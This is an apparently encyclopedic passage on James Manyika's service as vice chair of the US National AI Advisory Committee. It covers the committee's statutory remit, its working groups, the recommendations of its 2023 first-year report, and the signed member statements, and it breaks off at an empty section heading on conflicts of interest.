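# James Manyika on the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee

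## The committee and Manyika's post as vice chair

James Manyika is a Zimbabwean-American technology executive at Google and was the first vice chair of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC). The committee is a panel of outside experts that advises the US President and the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO), the White House office that coordinates federal work on AI. Congress provided for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Department of Commerce named the first 27 members in April 2022, with Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, as chair and Manyika as vice chair. Their first report to the President is dated May 2023.

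Manyika has a doctorate in AI and robotics from Oxford, but most of his career was in consulting. He spent more than twenty-five years at McKinsey & Company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' profile, *James Manyika*, and for thirteen years led its economic research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, where his work included technology. He joined Google in 2022 as a senior vice president working on the effects of technology on society. In April 2023 Google added Google Research and Google Labs to his job. The committee's first year was nearly over by then, so he did not run the company's research for most of that year.

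Manyika had sat on federal advisory boards before. He joined an innovation board at the Commerce Department in 2011 and was vice chair of President Obama's Global Development Council from 2012 to 2017. In 2017 he resigned from the Commerce Department's Digital Economy Board of Advisors after President Trump's remarks about the deadly violence in Charlottesville, Virginia. With the 2022 appointment, he returned to advising through the Commerce Department.

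### What Congress asked for

The act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defense authorization bill. It required the President to set up a National AI Initiative to keep the US lead in AI research, lead the world in "trustworthy AI", prepare the workforce, and coordinate research among civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence services. "Trustworthy AI" means AI with qualities such as safety, security, accountability and fairness.

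The U.S. Code, under *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, gives the NAIIO a coordinating role. Its director acts as the contact point on federal AI work for agencies, companies, universities and state governments, conducts public outreach, and helps agencies get access to what the Initiative produces. The director must also provide technical and administrative support to an interagency committee of federal officials and to NAIAC. The office therefore received NAIAC's advice and was also formally responsible for supporting the committee, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, handled the day-to-day administration.

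Congress listed thirteen subjects for NAIAC's advice, which the U.S. Code sets out under *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. Nearly half concern the Initiative's own workings:

- **The Initiative (six duties).** Whether it is meeting its goals, whether it needs updating, how it divides its activities and funding, whether its strategic plan is helping to keep the US in the lead, how well it is managed, and how agencies could use its resources in areas such as health care, cybersecurity and disaster recovery.
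- **Competitiveness and science (two).** The US position in AI, including the scale of its research investment by international comparison, and the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence".
- **Workers and regions (two).** Job displacement, training and the use of AI in training, with attention to people who face barriers to employment; and what AI could do for urban, Tribal and rural communities.
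- **Ethics and law (two).** Whether the Initiative deals adequately with ethical, legal, safety and security issues; and questions of accountability, including who answers for it when an AI system breaks existing law.
- **Allies (one).** Cooperation on research, technical standards and compatible regulation.

The phrase about artificial general intelligence is unusual for a statute of that date, as it became law almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. The term normally means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, though Congress did not define it in this section. Its inclusion put the technology's long-run direction within the committee's remit from the beginning, but the wording did not require members to produce a forecast.

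Congress also told the chair to create a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, covering issues such as bias, data security and legal standards. Vogel approved its creation in May 2022, but it had no members until April 2023, too late to contribute to the first report.

### Choosing the members

Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, announced the committee in September 2021 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Establishes National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. The same month, NIST invited nominations in the Federal Register's *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021). The agency sought people "eminent in their fields" from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories, and set a deadline of 25 October.

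By then the department had 487 nominations, according to the addenda to NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023). The call also covered the law enforcement subcommittee, so the 487 can't all be counted as candidates for the committee's 27 seats. Candidates went through a security and conflict-of-interest review, filed financial disclosures and certified that they were not registered lobbyists or foreign agents. The Secretary chose the members, though the law required her to consider recommendations from Congress, industry, scientific bodies and others.

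NIST published the members' names on 14 April 2022 in *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. Manyika is second on the list, as "Vice Chair", with Google as his affiliation. Other members came from large technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and from universities, nonprofits and the AFL-CIO union federation. In the announcement, the department said the public had nominated the members, but it did not disclose who had nominated Manyika or why Raimondo chose him as vice chair.

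Members were appointed to three-year terms and could serve a second. They were unpaid, apart from travel expenses, and served as special government employees, a status for outsiders who work for the government on a limited basis and are subject to federal ethics law while they do. One of the 27 members, Zoë Baird, head of the Markle Foundation, resigned in October 2022 to take a job in the Commerce Department, and the first-year report lists the remaining 26.

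### Powers of the committee and of the vice chair

NAIAC can make recommendations, but under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (September 2021) it functions "solely as an advisory body". It makes no rules for companies or agencies and spends no program money. NIST estimated the annual cost of running it at $300,000 plus the equivalent of one and a half staff. NIST's renewed *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) raised the estimate to about $750,000 and two staff, but the money was still for travel, meetings and contract support.

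Members do not fully control their timetable. A NIST employee, the Designated Federal Officer, calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda and may adjourn a meeting in the public interest. This arrangement follows the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the general law on outside groups that advise the government.

No one in government has to act on NAIAC's advice. The closest thing to an obligation is a clause in the U.S. Code that requires the interagency committee to "take into consideration" NAIAC's recommendations, along with existing reports and the views of universities, states, industry and other groups. When the first report appeared, NIST spokesperson Rich Press said in Nextgov/FCW's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023) that once the President and the NAIIO have the recommendations, "it is up to them to determine how they might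 be applied".

The vice chair had few formal powers. Under the 2021 charter, Manyika would act as chair when Vogel was absent or, if her post fell vacant, until the Secretary appointed a successor. He had no separate vote, no veto and no right to approve text. Like every other member, he had to state that his views were his own if he mentioned the committee in public statements made in a personal capacity.

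### The five working groups

The committee first met on 4 May 2022. Raimondo told members that the stakes were "too high" for them merely to turn up to meetings, and that she wanted strategies for both speeding up useful innovation and regulating AI, MeriTalk reported. Vogel then announced five working groups. Each member joined two, based on their interests and expertise, according to FedScoop's *National AI Advisory Committee establishes 5 working groups*.

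| Working group | Chair | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership in Trustworthy AI | Victoria Espinel, BSA (a software trade association) | How to assess and govern trustworthy AI in government and business |
| Leadership in Research and Development | Ayanna Howard, Ohio State University, and Ashley Llorens, Microsoft Research | US research leadership and long-term public investment |
| Supporting the U.S. Workforce and Providing Opportunity | Trooper Sanders, Benefits Data Trust (a nonprofit) | Education and training for work with AI |
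| U.S. Leadership and Competitiveness | Yll Bajraktari, Special Competitive Studies Project (a policy organization) | The NAIIO's operations, federal coordination and legal obstacles to it |
| International Cooperation | Zoë Baird, Markle Foundation, until October 2022; then Keith Strier, NVIDIA | Common policy and standards with allies, and fewer trade barriers |

The groups gathered information and drafted material for the whole committee to deliberate on. Vogel and Manyika sat in all five groups because of the posts they held. The other 24 members listed in the first-year report each sat in two.

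Like the chair, Manyika was entitled to take part in both the labor and research discussions, while a specialist in labor policy might not see the research drafts until the full committee took them up. He could therefore notice where the groups' work overlapped or carry ideas between them, and he probably did so at times.

Manyika's seat in every group is weak evidence that he influenced any particular passage. The membership list doesn't record who attended, who wrote the first draft or whose objections prevailed. Manyika chaired none of the groups, and the chairs were senior people with their own expertise and institutional interests. He was a member ex officio, so his seats don't indicate which subjects he cared about most, as another member's choice of groups might. Vogel held the same seats, so any argument for his authorship based on the seats alone would apply equally to her.

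Individual credit is even harder to assign because NAIAC presented the final text as the consensus of the full committee, adding that it did not necessarily represent the complete opinion of each member or of their employers. A member could accept a recommendation as part of the package without having proposed it or even liking it much. Attributing one of the actions to Manyika would require more specific evidence, such as minutes, a draft or a statement from him.

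### A deadline that passed before the appointments

Congress wanted a report by the start of January 2022, a year after the act's passage, and at least once every three years after that. Commerce did not establish the committee until September 2021, and nominations closed in late October. The appointments came more than three months after the first report was due.

The first-year report, dated May 2023, was about sixteen months past the statutory deadline. NIST announced it on 22 June in *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. The members produced the report within about a year of their first meeting. Most of the delay arose before Vogel and Manyika had a committee to run, so it would be unfair to blame them for it.

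### When Manyika's service ended

The best official evidence suggests that Manyika's time as vice chair ended in April 2025. NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), a January 2025 copy of the government's committee page, gives "April 2022 – April 2025" for him both as vice chair and as a member. The copy predates April 2025, so the second date can only be the scheduled end of his term and doesn't confirm that he served until then.

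The page seems to have been updated for at least some membership changes. It gives earlier end dates for two members, Sayan Chakraborty (January 2024) and Frank Pasquale (February 2024), so it is reasonable to trust that Manyika was still in post when it was current. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) also lists him as vice chair in May 2024. By then he had passed the two years that the first charter set for the position, but the charter let the Secretary change the length, so Raimondo presumably extended his term.

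The last three months are less certain. The January 2025 page still used the language of the Biden administration, which left office that month. Under the 2024 charter, members served at the Secretary's discretion, so a new Secretary could have ended the appointments early or renewed them. NIST's current page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, does not show whether either happened, because NIST now supplies the list of members only on request by email.

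Some biographies give April 2025 as the end of his service. An undated profile from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *James Manyika*, still lists him as vice chair but appears to be out of date. A 2026 biography for the AI commission of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, also titled *James Manyika*, uses the past tense, so he had evidently left by then. None of these official pages confirms the day he left, so April 2025 is best given as the scheduled end of his term.

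## What the first-year report recommended

### From draft to release

NAIAC released a draft of its first report on 25 April 2023 and discussed it in public the same day at the Commerce Department. Preparation had begun the previous autumn, and in October 2022 each working group heard from outside experts at Stanford University. At a meeting in North Carolina in February 2023, members started discussing which proposals to include. Vogel described this process in a panel discussion the day after the April meeting, transcribed in Brookings' *The Future of AI* (2023).

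The April text was not final. According to the prepared remarks in NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) Meeting*, NIST's director told members she looked forward to reading the final version. Nextgov's *President’s AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* covered the main leadership proposals in April, and all of these reappear in the version dated May, so the committee probably did not change its main ideas in the last weeks. NIST announced the finished report on 22 June.

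The report's official title is "NAIAC Year 1 Report", according to NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), a list of archived committee documents. Although the report contains 24 recommended actions, NIST lists it under "non-decisional documents", apart from the formal recommendations that the committee issued later.

Members may not have written all of the report themselves. In July 2022 NIST announced that it would hire the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, to do research for the committee and draft its reports, subject to members' approval. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, published the list of tasks, and in October 2022 it asked the committee to justify the contract or write its own report. The acknowledgements in NAIAC (2023) name dozens of people but do not mention the institute, so it is unclear how much the institute's staff wrote. This is another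 reason not to attribute any phrase to a particular member.

CAIDP also accused the committee of breaking federal law on advisory committees by withholding documents and not publishing its proposed recommendations around the time of the February meeting. After CAIDP sent a letter, the committee posted the comments it had received for its October meeting. By March 2023, the committee had received 51 comments in total.

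### Four themes and 24 actions

The report has 14 objectives under four themes, and each objective has between one and five recommended actions.

| Theme | Objectives, with the number of actions under each |
|---|---|
| Leadership in trustworthy AI (10 actions) | Put AI governance into practice (1); strengthen leadership, coordination and funding in the White House and across government (5); strengthen AI leadership in agencies (2); help small and medium-sized organizations (1); keep AI lawful and widen opportunity (1) |
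| Leadership in research and development (3) | Support research on AI in its social setting (1); measure progress in AI (1); create a national research resource (1) |
| Workforce and opportunity (6) | Modernize labor market data (1); build a federal workforce that can use AI (5) |
| International cooperation (5) | Deepen alliances and leadership (2); use AI for climate work (1); expand AI diplomacy (1); expand joint research (1) |

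The report has no separate theme for the competitiveness working group and covers its subject mostly under trustworthy AI. In a later summary, NAIAC (2024) described the 24 recommendations as "concrete actions for the White House", though many also needed money or legislation from Congress.

### Leadership in the White House

The committee thought too many offices shared responsibility for AI. The National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the economic and domestic policy councils all had a part in technology policy, as did the Commerce, State and Labor departments. Members saw duplicated work, and confusion among the businesses and civil society groups that dealt with these offices.

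The NAIIO was supposed to coordinate this work, but it had lacked a director since August 2022. For most of its existence it had the equivalent of three full-time employees, on loan from other parts of government. The post of US chief technology officer had been empty throughout the Biden administration. NAIAC asked the President to fill both posts immediately and to give the NAIIO at least six permanent full-time staff.

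Two further proposals would have created something new:

- **A Chief Responsible AI Officer.** This official would sit in the NAIIO or in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The officer would put trustworthy AI principles into effect across agencies and run a common strategy. The President could create the post by executive order.
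- **An Emerging Technology Council.** The Vice President could lead it, with cabinet secretaries and senior White House staff as members. It would give equal weight to civil rights, the economy and national security.

A new officer and a new council might have added to the confusion instead of reducing it. The committee said the council would not replace existing bodies and might be needed only until the NAIIO and its parent office were stronger. Members also presented these structures as alternatives, any of which could be sufficient. A President who built up the NAIIO and never created the council would not necessarily have been rejecting their advice, so a count of completed actions would be a poor measure of the report's influence.

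Funding was also a problem. The 2020 act authorized more than $1 billion for AI work at four agencies in fiscal year 2021, but an authorization only permits spending, and Congress did not provide the full amount.

### Wider use of NIST's framework

NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system, from design through to use. The committee wanted federal agencies to adopt it, or something similar, and proposed a trial:

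1. The President issues an executive order directing at least three agencies to put the AI RMF into practice.
2. Within a year, those agencies report on the benefits, the difficulties and the potential for wider use.
3. OMB, the NAIIO or another body reviews the results and decides whether to expand the program.

A trial at three agencies could have shown whether the AI Risk Management Framework was workable in government, but it would have given only weak evidence that the framework makes systems safer, because the committee did not propose a comparison group or a measure of harm avoided.

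For companies, NAIAC suggested training and sharing good practice. It also suggested two stronger tools, purchasing rules and conditions on federal funding, though these would affect only companies that wanted federal contracts or grants. For example, OMB could guide agencies to make sure their contractors had adopted the AI RMF or a similar framework.

Three other actions supported the same approach. The committee asked for adequate funding for NIST's AI work, including facilities for testing AI systems, but did not name a sum. It wanted NIST and the State Department to promote the AI RMF abroad through translations, workshops and technical help, partly to make foreign rules easier for American companies to follow. It also proposed a task force of several agencies to help small and medium-sized organizations, which rarely have staff for this work. The task force would set up a body with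 public and private funding to produce free training materials, ways of testing systems, and methods for "red-teaming", or deliberately trying to make a system fail.

### A senior AI official in each agency

The report's most detailed proposal was for agency AI officials, and it began with evidence that agencies were not following existing orders. Executive Order 13859, from 2019, required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for approaching AI. Of 40 cabinet departments and independent regulators, 36 had not done so. Executive Order 13960, from 2020, required agencies to publish an inventory of their own uses of AI. Of 23 large agencies known to have used AI significantly in 2020, 13 had published no inventory.

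NAIAC also reported that about 80% of a broader group of 220 agencies had no public inventory. That number is less reliable because the order did not make clear whether an agency with nothing to disclose had to publish a notice. The figures come from a Stanford study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho. Ho was a member of NAIAC's trustworthy AI and competitiveness groups, so his research may have contributed to this recommendation.

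The committee partly blamed a lack of senior people in charge. The 2020 order required agencies to name an official responsible for carrying it out, but they could give the job to junior staff with little authority. Members preferred the model of a 2018 law on the use of evidence in government, under which each agency had to appoint a chief data officer and OMB issued guidance on the role.

They therefore suggested a new executive order requiring agencies to name a senior official for AI and provide the authority, money and staff for the job. The order would apply at least to cabinet departments and the other major agencies covered by a federal law on financial management. An agency could appoint a Chief AI Officer or give the duties to its existing technology or information chief. Nextgov noted that the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services already had Chief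 AI Officer posts. If the order called for Chief AI Officers, OMB would issue a memorandum on how to choose them and what powers they needed.

Suppose an agency wanted to buy software that flags doubtful benefit claims. Under the committee's plan, an agency official would first ask whether AI was the right tool. If so, the agency would require the vendor to provide evidence for what it says the software can do, test the software against the existing process, and check how it affected different groups of people. People would need a way to report harm and have it remedied. The official would answer to the agency's leaders and coordinate with the White House, where the Office of Management and Budget would bring deputy secretaries together to discuss AI across government.

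The plan has two weak points. The official would be responsible for both promoting AI in the agency and policing it, and those duties could conflict when a popular project turned out to be risky. The committee also proposed a new executive order to address widespread neglect of earlier ones, but named no penalty for agencies that ignored it. In the plan's favor, a named senior official is easier to hold to account than a whole agency, and some agencies may have failed to comply only because nobody had the time or authority.

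A companion action was for the government to finish and fund the work that earlier laws and orders required. OMB's final guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, expected in March 2022, was overdue. The government's personnel office had also missed a July 2022 deadline to create a job category for AI specialists.

### Civil rights enforcement

Laws against discrimination already apply when an employer or landlord uses an algorithm, but violations can be hard to prove. A rejected job applicant usually can't see what data the company's system used or how it treated other groups, and federal investigators may have the same difficulty.

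NAIAC recommended at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department, whose civil rights program on AI listed a single attorney. The committee endorsed the department's request for 24 full-time employees, including 15 attorneys, but that request may already have been out of date. In April 2023 Nextgov reported that Congress had funded 16 attorney positions for fiscal year 2023, which matches the one existing attorney plus the 15 requested. The office was already asking to increase that number to 25.

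The committee also asked the government to study and decide whether civil investigative demands, which are orders to hand over documents or other information for an investigation, "would be helpful" in cases of discrimination by algorithms. The Justice Department can already issue them in antitrust cases and in cases of fraud against the government. Extending them to algorithmic discrimination would have been one of the more forceful measures in the report, but the committee did not recommend it outright.

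### Research and computing power

The first research action was broad investment in "sociotechnical" research, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. A sociotechnical study of a hiring system would check how accurately it ranks résumés, as a purely technical test might, but also how managers use the rankings, how applicants fare, and whether the employer needed AI for the task. The committee found that the government had no system for identifying how much of its AI funding went to such work. It wanted the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund new methods and NIST to turn them into repeatable tests, but did not propose a budget.

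Members also proposed an AI Research and Innovation Observatory to track technical progress, federal spending and the effects of AI around the world. It would identify neglected areas of research and publish its findings at least once every three years, ideally more often. That minimum was very slow for a field in which, as members wrote, breakthroughs were accelerating. The observatory would monitor industry research, but the committee did not propose any power to make companies share unpublished results, so the observatory would have had trouble seeing the most advanced systems before their release.

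The third action was to build the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers who lack their own. A federal task force had published a plan in January 2023, and NAIAC asked the White House to carry it out with Congress. The committee cautioned against "further centralization of power within industry" and supported spreading the work among several providers. This is striking in a consensus document, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell cloud computing and had executives on the committee.

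### Jobs, training and immigration

The Labor Department's job statistics described the national economy well but were often too slow and too general to help a worker or training college in a particular town. The committee wanted more detailed, up-to-date local data, with privacy rules as strict as those for the census. It supported continued strong budget requests for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which had sought $673.4 million for fiscal year 2023, compared with $587 million the year before.

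To show the scale of the change, members cited an estimate that in about 60% of jobs, at least a third of the work could be automated by 2030. The estimate comes from *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, a McKinsey study from Manyika's time at the firm. The study is well known, so anyone on the committee could have suggested it.

The other workforce actions mostly concerned the government's own staff. One asked for an overall plan, and three filled it in:

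- **New recruits.** A United States Digital Service Academy would be a full university on the model of the military academies, with a first class of 500. Graduates would repay their education with five years of government service. Existing colleges could offer similar degrees on the same terms.
- **Current staff.** The government would create career paths in AI, including for ethicists, and offer training to employees in general.
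- **Short-term experts.** Existing fellowships and technology teams would expand. One option was a civilian reserve whose members would work for the government for up to 38 days a year.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier federal panel, had already proposed both the academy and the reserve. NAIAC's main addition was ethics and social science alongside the technical training.

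The last recommended action was to lower immigration barriers for technology workers. More than half of the US AI workforce and about 66% of US AI graduates were born abroad, but the law capped the main skilled-work visa at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with graduate degrees. NAIAC described the caps and the long waits for permanent residency but did not specify new limits.

### Work with other countries

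Besides promoting the AI RMF, the committee wanted the US to deepen its alliances on AI, possibly through an accord or summits, with particular attention to Asia and the Global South. It asked for more money for two new State Department offices for technology diplomacy. It also proposed a coalition on AI and climate, because existing climate models work well for the whole planet but poorly for local effects.

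The most concrete proposal was a Multilateral AI Research Institute. NSF and the State Department would set it up with allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK. It would have at least one physical center in the US, and Congress would provide at least $60 million over five years. NSF already had the legal authority to begin, so the main obstacle was funding.

### Few requirements for AI developers

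Most of the report is about how the government organizes itself, what it funds and which voluntary standards it promotes. None of the 24 actions would require a company to get a license before training or releasing an AI model, or to submit it for safety testing. In the introduction, members wrote that the US "must proactively establish mandates and mechanisms" for trustworthy AI, but almost all the specific mandates they proposed were for federal agencies.

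The committee's remit partly explains this. Vogel said at Brookings that members had read their mandate strictly, as advice to the President and the White House. A President can direct agencies by executive order but would probably need Congress to create a licensing system. But members were willing to ask Congress for money and for laws on other subjects. The need for consensus among technology executives, academics, a union official and civil rights advocates may also have kept stronger proposals out. Four members called for binding legislation in a separate statement.

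ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the committee had held its expert panels, and members left most of the work on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to their second and third years. At the April meeting, Raimondo said that proper regulation takes time and asked for ways to prevent harm sooner, "like this week, next month, three months, six months", Nextgov reported. The report recommended little that could be done that soon. The vacant posts could be filled quickly, but the AI RMF trial alone would take a year.

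### Existential risk

The report mentions existential risk only twice and does not define it. The term usually means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The first mention is in the section on sociotechnical research, where NAIAC said that research on AI governance should identify new forms of harm from automation, "including existential risks". The second follows a list of international agreements, which members thought could help "reduce direct and existential risks of harm".

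Neither passage explains how such a disaster might happen or how likely it is. None of the 24 actions is specifically about preventing one, although better testing and the proposed observatory might have helped spot dangerous capabilities. The committee did not assess progress toward artificial general intelligence, though Congress had listed it among the subjects for advice. The term appears only where the report reproduces the committee's legal duties. NIST lists a separate committee statement on AI and existential risk from October 2023.

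## What Manyika and other members said in their own names

NAIAC presented its first-year report as the consensus of its members, so texts that members signed in their own names are better evidence of what each one thought. Manyika signed only one, the letter to President Biden at the front of the report, which Vogel also signed.

### The letter to the President

Vogel and Manyika started with what AI could do for the country, from automating everyday tasks to detecting cancer early. They wrote that spreading those benefits fairly would take deliberate action, and that governance should begin with "alignment on standards and best practices". Because AI crosses borders, they wanted governance that users could understand and that worked under many legal systems.

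Their most specific advice was to assess a system's potential risks and benefits for a particular use and audience before deciding whether and how to develop or deploy it.

If an office used a language model to summarize routine meetings, a mistake would usually be a nuisance. But if a hospital used the same model for patients' records, a summary might leave out an allergy and someone could die. Under Vogel and Manyika's approach, the hospital could reasonably reject a model that was good enough for the office.

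This is sensible for organizations that use AI, but harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, who can't predict every use before training it. Vogel and Manyika did not address that problem, or say who should make the decision or what should happen to a company that got it wrong. Their test covered development as well as deployment, so in principle it could lead a company not to build a system.

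The harms they listed were errors and attacks that undermine public trust or could break the law, misuse for hacking and misinformation, biased systems that discriminate on a large scale, and privacy and security problems. They acknowledged that the committee had not yet addressed AI in criminal justice. They did not mention existential risk, which the report mentions only twice. The omission is poor evidence of Manyika's own opinion, since a two-page letter introducing a consensus document leaves out a great deal.

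Manyika endorsed the letter by signing it, but he may not have drafted it. At least one phrase sounds more like Vogel. The letter has a warning about "scaled discrimination", and in the Brookings discussion on 26 April 2023 she described AI as a potential weapon that could be "scaling discrimination". Other people in the field use similar language, so this is only a hint, but Vogel also runs a nonprofit whose purpose is to reduce bias in AI.

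The wording also changed between April and the final version. Government Technology's *National AI Committee*, an article about the draft, quotes a passage calling for governance that is workable for users "across the globe". The same passage in the final letter has "throughout society" instead. Either signatory or a member of staff could have made the change.

### Manyika's public remarks

The committee recorded its public meetings and kept minutes, but the written accounts mostly quote people other than Manyika. MeriTalk's article on the first meeting, in May 2022, quotes Vogel and Raimondo. In April 2023 the director of NIST thanked Vogel and Manyika by name for their service, but the thanks don't show what Manyika contributed. Manyika was not among the four members who discussed the draft at Brookings the following day.

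Manyika spoke about AI in public during the committee's first year, but as a Google executive. *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* (Robison, 2022) covers his appearance at a Fortune conference in San Francisco less than a week after ChatGPT's release. He said there that Google must be thoughtful about AI's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges". His remark is consistent with the letter, but many executives at AI companies were saying similar things, so it doesn't help identify his influence on the committee's text.

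The clearest written record of his role at a meeting is the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Final Meeting Agenda* (2024), from a year after the first report. It lists him and Vogel for the welcome and closing remarks on 2 May 2024, and for a 45-minute discussion of the second-year report. He was also one of three people due to brief the committee on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence and its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.

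Manyika was also co-chair of the UN advisory body. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, introduced him as co-chair at Davos, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*. Manyika helped lead both the UN body and the US committee he was due to brief about it at the May meeting. The agenda gave his Google title beside his name.

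The overlap between his roles was probably useful, because Congress had asked NAIAC for advice on international cooperation. But it makes his remarks harder to interpret, since anything he said in the briefing may have been the UN body's position. The agenda is only a schedule and doesn't record what he said.

### Possible traces in the footnotes

The committee's estimate of how much work could be automated came from McKinsey, Manyika's former employer. The same page of the first-year report cites a second McKinsey publication, on hiring people for their skills instead of their degrees. Manyika belonged to the workforce group ex officio and may have suggested both sources.

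This is weak evidence, because members used the figure as background, introduced it as "one of numerous estimates", and did not need it to justify better labor statistics. The same method would also credit Manyika with passages that someone else more likely contributed. For example, the committee relied on publications from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, on whose board Manyika had served, for its findings on agencies that had ignored executive orders and for its proposed multilateral research institute. But Ho, the Stanford institute's associate director, co-wrote the study of the agencies and is the more obvious source for those findings.

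### The signed statements

Neither Manyika nor Vogel wrote a member perspective, the name for the signed statements at the back of the report. They already had the letter for their own remarks, so little can be inferred from this. Ten of the other 24 members contributed perspectives, six individually and four together.

| Members | Affiliation | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Sayan Chakraborty | Workday, a business software company | Regulation that builds trust and leaves room for innovation |
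| Jack Clark | Anthropic, an AI developer | Better measurement of AI systems and the wider field |
| Victoria Espinel | BSA, a software trade association | Wider use of the AI RMF by government and companies |
| Paula Goldman | Salesforce, a business software company | Guardrails for generative AI, and faster policymaking |
| Susan Gonzales | AIandYou, a nonprofit | Including underrepresented communities |
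| Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale | Data & Society, a research institute; Vera, an AI risk company; the AFL-CIO Technology Institute; Brooklyn Law School | Basing AI policy on rights, with new legislation |
| Christina Montgomery | IBM | Regulation based on risk, and asking whether some technology should exist at all |

Most of these statements support the report and stress particular points. Only the joint statement amounts to a partial dissent. Data & Society, Haven's institute, published it separately as *Member Perspective*, with a notice that the four were speaking only for themselves.

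### The case for starting from rights

Haven, O'Sullivan, Ballantyne and Pasquale welcomed many of the recommendations as answers to immediate needs, but complained that the committee had no strategy behind them. Because technology keeps changing, they wanted to base the committee's work on lasting values, and had argued for using the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The White House published the Blueprint in October 2022 with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The report cites the Blueprint, but the four members called this "insufficient".

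They next argued that AI companies had accumulated so much money, data, computing power and talent, and the evidence of harm was so strong, that agency action and executive orders would not be enough. They wrote that civil and human rights should come before corporate concerns and that Congress should pass laws, beginning with comprehensive data privacy protection. After that, they wanted public interest audits with public participation, and impact assessments that would lead to remedies for people a system had harmed.

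They also listed subjects that the committee had neglected, including AI in the criminal legal system and the position of workers, especially in low-paid and insecure jobs, whose employers use algorithms to hire, monitor and fire them. They were concerned too about humanlike AI systems in areas such as care work, education and housing, where people may not notice that they are dealing with AI. They wanted the committee to make members' disagreements public and to hold much more public debate.

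A landlord's tenant-screening software shows how this differs from the letter's approach. A landlord who weighed risks and benefits might accept the software because it was accurate on average and saved time. If the law started from rights, a rejected tenant would be entitled to an explanation and a human review, however well the software worked for everyone else. The two approaches can be combined, and Vogel and Manyika did ask for rules consistent with civil liberties and human rights, but they did not identify any protection that should hold regardless of the benefits.

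The committee and the four dissenters were closer on principles than the joint statement suggests. In the report's introduction, members set out "core beliefs" that match all five principles of the Blueprint, including a right to know about automated decisions and to have some recourse, such as human intervention. But none of the 24 actions would have Congress write the five protections into law, and this was the main difference between the two sides.

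The committee's remit to advise the President does not fully explain the omission. A President can propose legislation, and in a January 2023 newspaper article Biden had already called for laws on privacy and on how technology companies use algorithms. The committee could have supported legislation by agreeing with him. In their joint statement, the four members did not specify who would carry out the audits, which systems the audits would cover, or what penalties a company would face.

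The committee responded to several of the complaints. The law enforcement subcommittee had members by the time the final report appeared, so the demand to convene it was partly out of date, though in August CAIDP could still find no public information about the subcommittee's work. NAIAC later set up a working group on rights-respecting AI and made a further recommendation on the AI RMF in October 2023. By May 2024 its agenda included draft recommendations on testing police AI tools in the field and on privacy protections for civil rights in government. These responses covered subjects missing from the first report, but they appear to have been mostly advice on how public agencies should behave, and the four members had also wanted laws binding companies.

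### Clark's case for measurement

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about the more technical problem of measurement: "You can't manage what you can't measure." He said that developers dealing with a harmful trait in a model usually notice odd behavior first, then find a way to measure it, and finally add the measurement to their regular tests to see whether the trait is getting better or worse. Clark thought that policymakers needed something similar for the whole field, and that much of the report would help provide it. The proposed AI observatory is the clearest example.

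Both approaches to governance depend on measurement. A regulator can't weigh a system's risks without evidence, and a tenant's right against discrimination is hard to enforce if nobody has compared the rejection rates of different groups. But a company that chooses what to measure in its own tests may overlook the harms that matter most to outsiders, which is a good reason for the public audits in the joint statement. Clark did not say whether companies should have to publish their results or let outsiders check them.

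### Demands from outside the committee

In a March letter to the committee, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (2023) made many of the same demands as the joint statement. It wanted the report to support new AI laws and putting the Blueprint into legislation. It asked for US policy to follow the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and for the White House to begin its overdue rules on federal agencies' use of AI. It also recommended ending facial recognition for mass surveillance and limiting lethal autonomous weapons.

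The committee agreed that the guidance for agencies was overdue and wrote favorably about the OECD principles. It did not recommend the legislation or the limits on weapons, and left facial recognition to the law enforcement subcommittee.

The advocacy group's complaint about public participation was well founded. The group compared NAIAC with the federal task force on the National AI Research Resource, which had published an interim report, invited comments for about five weeks, received 24 responses and held a public listening session. NAIAC counted 51 comments but lists only nine as individual submissions, three of them from the Center for AI and Digital Policy itself. The other 42 appear to be questions and comments people entered when they registered for the first meeting. NAIAC had largely settled its main recommendations by the time it released its draft.

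### Company employees and conflicts of interest

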